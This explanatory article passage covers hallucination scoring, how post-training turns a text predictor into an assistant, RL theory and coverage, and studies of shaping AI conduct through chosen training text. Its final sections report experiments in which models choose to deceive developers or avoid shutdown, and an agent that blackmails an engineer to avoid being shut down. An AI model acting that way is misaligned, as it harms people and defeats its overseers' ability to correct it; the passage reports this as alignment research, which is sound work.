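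They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and one that is 95 percent sure would gain half a point (0.95 − 0.05 × 9). They want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

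The mathematical case for blaming tests is stronger than the empirical evidence. Guessing maximises the score under such grading, but that doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from it. Vempala, in a talk on the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the work "entirely theoretical", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but doesn't separate them by experiment.

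At least one current benchmark does penalise wrong answers but not refusals. On AA-Omniscience, a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79 percent of answers correct, which would give it a score of at least 58 even if all its other answers were wrong. (The test has changed slightly in the meantime.)

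Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate on this test, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8 percent. A model that small can't have memorised many obscure facts, so it has probably learned to decline the questions it can't answer.

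## How is a text predictor turned into a useful assistant, and what labels does that need?

Pretraining raises the probability of whatever token came next in existing text. Post-training uses the same network and a very similar gradient, but takes the tokens from answers written as examples, answers people preferred, or answers that passed a test.

| Stage | What training makes more probable | Who or what judges it |
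|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token of existing text | Nobody |
| Demonstrations | The next token of an example answer | Whoever wrote or chose the example |
| Preference training | The model's own answers, if they score well | A reward model trained on comparisons |
| Checkable rewards | The model's own answers, if they pass | An answer key, a software test or a proof checker |

### Demonstrations, preferences and tests

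Training on demonstrations keeps the likelihood objective and changes only the text. If the example answer about the moon landing begins "People went to the moon", the loss on "went" is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, just as it would be on a web page.

Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing a good one, so preference training asks people to compare. The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. Its loss for one comparison is:

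loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the reward model gives a 73 percent probability to the choice the person made, so the loss is 0.31. Minimizing this loss is again maximum likelihood, applied to people's choices instead of their writing. The language model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

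With checkable rewards, a program scores the model's output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers, as well as hybrids that run tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style or safety.

Reinforcement learning uses nearly the same correction as pretraining. In the earlier example with three tokens, the model gave them probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the text contained the second, and the gradient on the scores was (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). If the model itself drew the second token while writing an answer, a common method multiplies that gradient by the finished answer's reward minus the average reward for the model's attempts at the same prompt. If the difference is 0.5, the gradient is (0.25, −0.35, 0.1) and the token becomes more probable. If it is −0.5, the signs flip and the token becomes less probable. If all the attempts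 get the same reward, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

An even simpler method is to have the model attempt each problem, discard the failed attempts, and train it on the others with the ordinary next-token loss. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) treats this as a form of reinforcement learning, though each round also trains the model on demonstrations it wrote itself.

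Rewards based only on the final answer leave the model's reasoning unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that these rewards aren't enough to make the written reasoning point clearly to the answer, or to make the answer depend on that reasoning.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT made the combination of demonstrations and preferences well known (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). About 40 contractors supplied the labels. They wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

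The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and that fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

The small model was better than the large one at doing what customers asked, though it had no more factual knowledge. Most of those requests were for writing or brainstorming rather than for facts. Contractors who had supplied no training data gave similar rankings, which suggests that the judges weren't just favouring a model trained on their own preferences. There was still a good deal of disagreement behind the overall preference, since pairs of training contractors agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time.

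The relevance of the labels mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks, and the resulting model did slightly worse than GPT-3 trained on the 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections contained a lot of classification and short factual questions, which few customers wanted.

Even on the demonstrations, likelihood was a poor guide to when to stop training. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the data, which would normally be a reason to stop. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes because they found that further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

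### How much human feedback do developers use now?

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many human judgements go into their assistants, but open recipes give some idea. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used one from the Olmo 3 project with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, many times more than InstructGPT had. People didn't have to compare the answers in each pair, because the method, called delta learning, pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as preferred.

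Anthropic still uses a preference model, but it also uses its models to produce training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which Claude drafts a user's request, improves it, answers it, and then rewrites the answer to fit Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. People wrote most of that statement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), although its list of authors includes "several Claude models".

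*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checkable rewards remove the need for human ratings. They still require labels, because someone has to write each problem and supply the answer or the test. They save work because one answer key can score many different attempts, while a demonstration gives the model only one answer to copy. Much of the human work has therefore moved from judging individual answers to writing principles, problems and tests.

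### How far can a reward move the probabilities?

Developers often add a penalty to stop reinforcement learning from moving the model too far from where it started. InstructGPT had one because a reward model makes mistakes, and a model that chases its score too hard will find them. For a single prompt, write p(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

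Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / p(y))

To find the best π, multiply each starting probability by e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>, then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

q(y) = p(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(q(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves:

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / q(y))

Training can't change the first term. The sum in the second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals q. So the optimum is q, the starting probabilities reweighted by the reward.

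Suppose a good answer has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and β is 0.25. The good answer's weight is then multiplied by e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55:

| Probability before training | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00005 |

A weaker penalty would change the last row. With β at 0.05, the optimum gives the one-in-a-million answer a probability of 0.998, and some developers use no penalty. But the model has to write the answer before training can reward it, and its chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts is 0.1 percent. In practice, reinforcement learning therefore depends on the starting model giving good answers a reasonable probability. Wang reaches a related result for a simplified version of this training, in which the accuracy of the pretrained model's predictions determines how many plausible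 continuations post-training has to choose from.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a base model covers the responses that occur in its training source. Their coverage profile is the share of those responses that the model makes at least N times too improbable:

Cov<sub>N</sub> = probability that (true probability of response) / (model's probability) ≥ N

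A smaller value means better coverage. N is roughly a number of attempts, because a model that gives the only right answer a probability of 1/N needs about N attempts to produce it.

Two models show how this differs from the loss. Each answers five questions that have one right answer:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.05 on all five | Almost 1 on four, 0.001 on the fifth |
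| Average loss per answer (nats) | 3.00 | 1.38 |
| Cov<sub>100</sub> | 0 | 0.2 |
| Solved in one attempt | 5% | 80% |
| Solved within 100 attempts | 99% | 82% |

The second model has the lower loss and is far better with one attempt, but the first model does better with 100 attempts and a checker to pick out the right one. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio in the definition, whereas the coverage profile measures how often the ratio is very large. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for success when a checker picks the best of N answers. They consider its role in reinforcement learning less well understood.

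Their main result is that maximum likelihood tends to produce good coverage even when the loss over a whole response is large. An error of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 1,000 tokens. The simplest bound, Cov<sub>N</sub> ≤ KL/(ln N − 1), then allows a value of 28 for N = 100, which is useless for a share that can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues instead bound the coverage profile directly, for the model with the highest likelihood on the training examples:

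Cov<sub>N</sub> ≤ constant × (A / ln N + B)

A and B shrink as the number of training examples grows, and increase with the variety of predictors the network can represent. B counts only predictors that differ by a large factor, and that factor grows with N. Response length doesn't appear directly in either.

The proof uses the fact that the loss is logarithmic. Whenever the model gives a training response a probability N times too low, its total loss rises by at least ln N compared with the true probabilities. A model that did this often would have a lower likelihood than some other available model, so training wouldn't have chosen it. Rare events can still greatly increase the loss while barely reducing coverage. If something happens once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 will usually miss it, and the maximum-likelihood model will give it a probability of zero. The expected loss is then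 infinite, but the model fails to cover only 0.01 percent of cases.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that training finds the highest likelihood. For a simplified model, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can give worse coverage on longer responses, and that rescaling the gradient at each step fixes this. Good coverage of the training text helps only if that text contains good answers. Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for web text, because its true probabilities are unknown. The experiments used small reasoning tasks on networks of points, where coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept falling. Coverage predicted success over many attempts better than the KL divergence did.

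Loss can still predict the outcome very well when the models are similar. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. The models' ranking by pretraining loss nearly matched their ranking by puzzle score after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. A smaller test on mathematics showed a similar pattern. All the chess models learned from the same kind of games, so a lower loss probably came with better coverage too.

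### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Much of this dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many. It concluded that the base model could already produce all the trained model's lines of reasoning, and that the training had made some correct ones less likely to appear.

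Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the decisions that training changes. They compared a base model of 4 billion parameters with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. The two models disagreed about the likeliest next token at only about 4 percent of positions:

| How the solution was written | Solved per attempt |
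|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4 percent of the tokens recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. The base model could evidently write most of a solution itself once a few tokens had been chosen for it. Those tokens had large effects because each became part of the context for everything that followed, and the solutions nearly doubled in length. Sharpening the base model's own probabilities, or inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule, didn't produce the same gain. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 percent, which suggests that training had made the model's attempts somewhat less varied.

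Other experiments found that training can widen the range of problems a model solves. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished base models with a billion parameters. When applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised success on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent with one attempt, and also raised success within 32 attempts. The range narrowed only when they first trained the model on one demonstration per problem. The reported gains exclude some of the earliest runs, which did not improve at all. Direct reinforcement learning also worked less well on harder problems unless the pretraining text had included more mathematics. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters likewise kept their lead over their base versions, though only up to 16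 attempts.

Shen and colleagues saw both effects in chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move. By the formula above, reweighting could raise a move's probability from 4 percent to 69 percent, so it can look a lot like discovery.

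*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple sub-tasks can create abilities the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and the base model gets each right a quarter of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never be rewarded for a correct final answer. If separate exercises reward each step, with β at 0.25 as before, its accuracy on each step rises to about 95 percent, and its chance of getting all ten right rises to 59 percent. The model can now often solve a problem it almost never solved before, only because it has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

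Developers can also choose the order in which a model gets its problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model gets no reward on the problems it most needs to learn from. It argues that a curriculum, an ordered series of problems, can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

Large values of *k* also overstate what base models can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 256 times would get a given problem right 23 percent of the time. A user who gets one answer also has little use for an ability that appears once in 256 attempts. The evidence fits a middle position in which reinforcement learning works with what the base model can already write, but can make rare steps reliable and combine them into solutions that the base model would almost never write.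 Most of these experiments used models with under 10 billion parameters, so they don't show how much much longer training could improve a much larger model.

### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

If a shortage of problems with known answers limits reinforcement learning, ordinary text can supply more, because every next token is a known answer. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before each prediction and gave it a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text. On the hardest tokens, accuracy was 23.8 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for ordinary prediction.

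They presented this as a way to learn from web text in general, but tested it on 4,428 contest problems with solutions, starting from a model that could already reason. Unlike the log loss, the reward also doesn't train the model to learn the true probabilities, because always making the most likely guess earns the most reward. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) makes a related criticism: text usually has many valid continuations, so matching one of them is only a "pseudo-reward".

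Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, keep the logarithm. The model writes a short thought before predicting a token, and the reward is the improvement in the prediction:

reward = ln p(next token | context, thought) − ln p(next token | context)

A slightly older, averaged copy of the model supplies the second term. Suppose the text reads "8,051 =" and a thought about factors raises the probability of "83" from 0.1 to 0.9. The reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. A thought that lowered the probability to 0.01 would get about −2.3. No one has to supply an answer key, and the model doesn't have to guess the token exactly to get a positive reward.

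On a model of 1.7 billion parameters, this method raised the average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while further ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After identical post-training, the two models scored 42.5 and 39.9 respectively. The gains on a 12-billion-parameter model were much larger at first, but later training narrowed the gap in science from 23 points to 6. The method also has to generate several thoughts for each token it learns from, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to only one token per document.

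### Shaping conduct by choosing the text

Developers can also change how an assistant behaves through prediction alone, by choosing what it reads. Tice and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and varied what the text said about AI. They then described situations in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and asked each base model to choose between a good and a bad action. These are the percentages of bad choices:

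| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| About 1% added, with AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| About 1% added, with AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Models wrote the added documents, about 2,800 for each question in the first column. The second column is more convincing because no documents matched its questions. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. But choosing between two written options is an easy test, and a model that passes it could still behave differently when given tools and a long task.

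*Teaching Claude Why* tested how models behave in longer fictional scenarios. In one, a model acting as an agent learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence of an engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. Anthropic attributes the blackmail to Claude's safety training having consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on pretraining and continued the prompt like a dramatic story about an AI. GPT-3 had treated the request about the moon landing as a list of exercises for much the same reason.

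Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. None of these texts were written about the blackmail test, yet the model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

They also compared kinds of demonstration. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in dilemmas very similar to the three test scenarios, cut the average rate of misconduct in those scenarios only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and asked Claude for advice, did at least as well. But without the final step in preparing those answers, in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution, the rate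 was 19 percent.

Anthropic doesn't claim that training on chosen text is enough. A model could still learn to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating, and one that showed no misconduct in known scenarios might still misbehave in others.

### Is the result still a next-token predictor?

*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) argues that "next-token predictor" describes how an assistant produces text but not what it has learned. McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would make, and the other has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a predictor.

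When training raises the probability of a good answer from 0.1 to 0.86, people still write that answer only a tenth of the time. The new probability therefore predicts their text worse than the old one did, by 1.45 nats per answer. It is now how often the assistant will give the answer, and no longer an estimate of how often people would.

But the comparison with the second chess program exaggerates how far assistants have moved from prediction. That program explores every game, while reinforcement learning explores only what the model is already fairly likely to write. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain remained even when the base model wrote 96 percent of the tokens. Anthropic's blackmail tests suggest that in situations post-training didn't cover, an assistant may still do what the stories in its pretraining text make likely.
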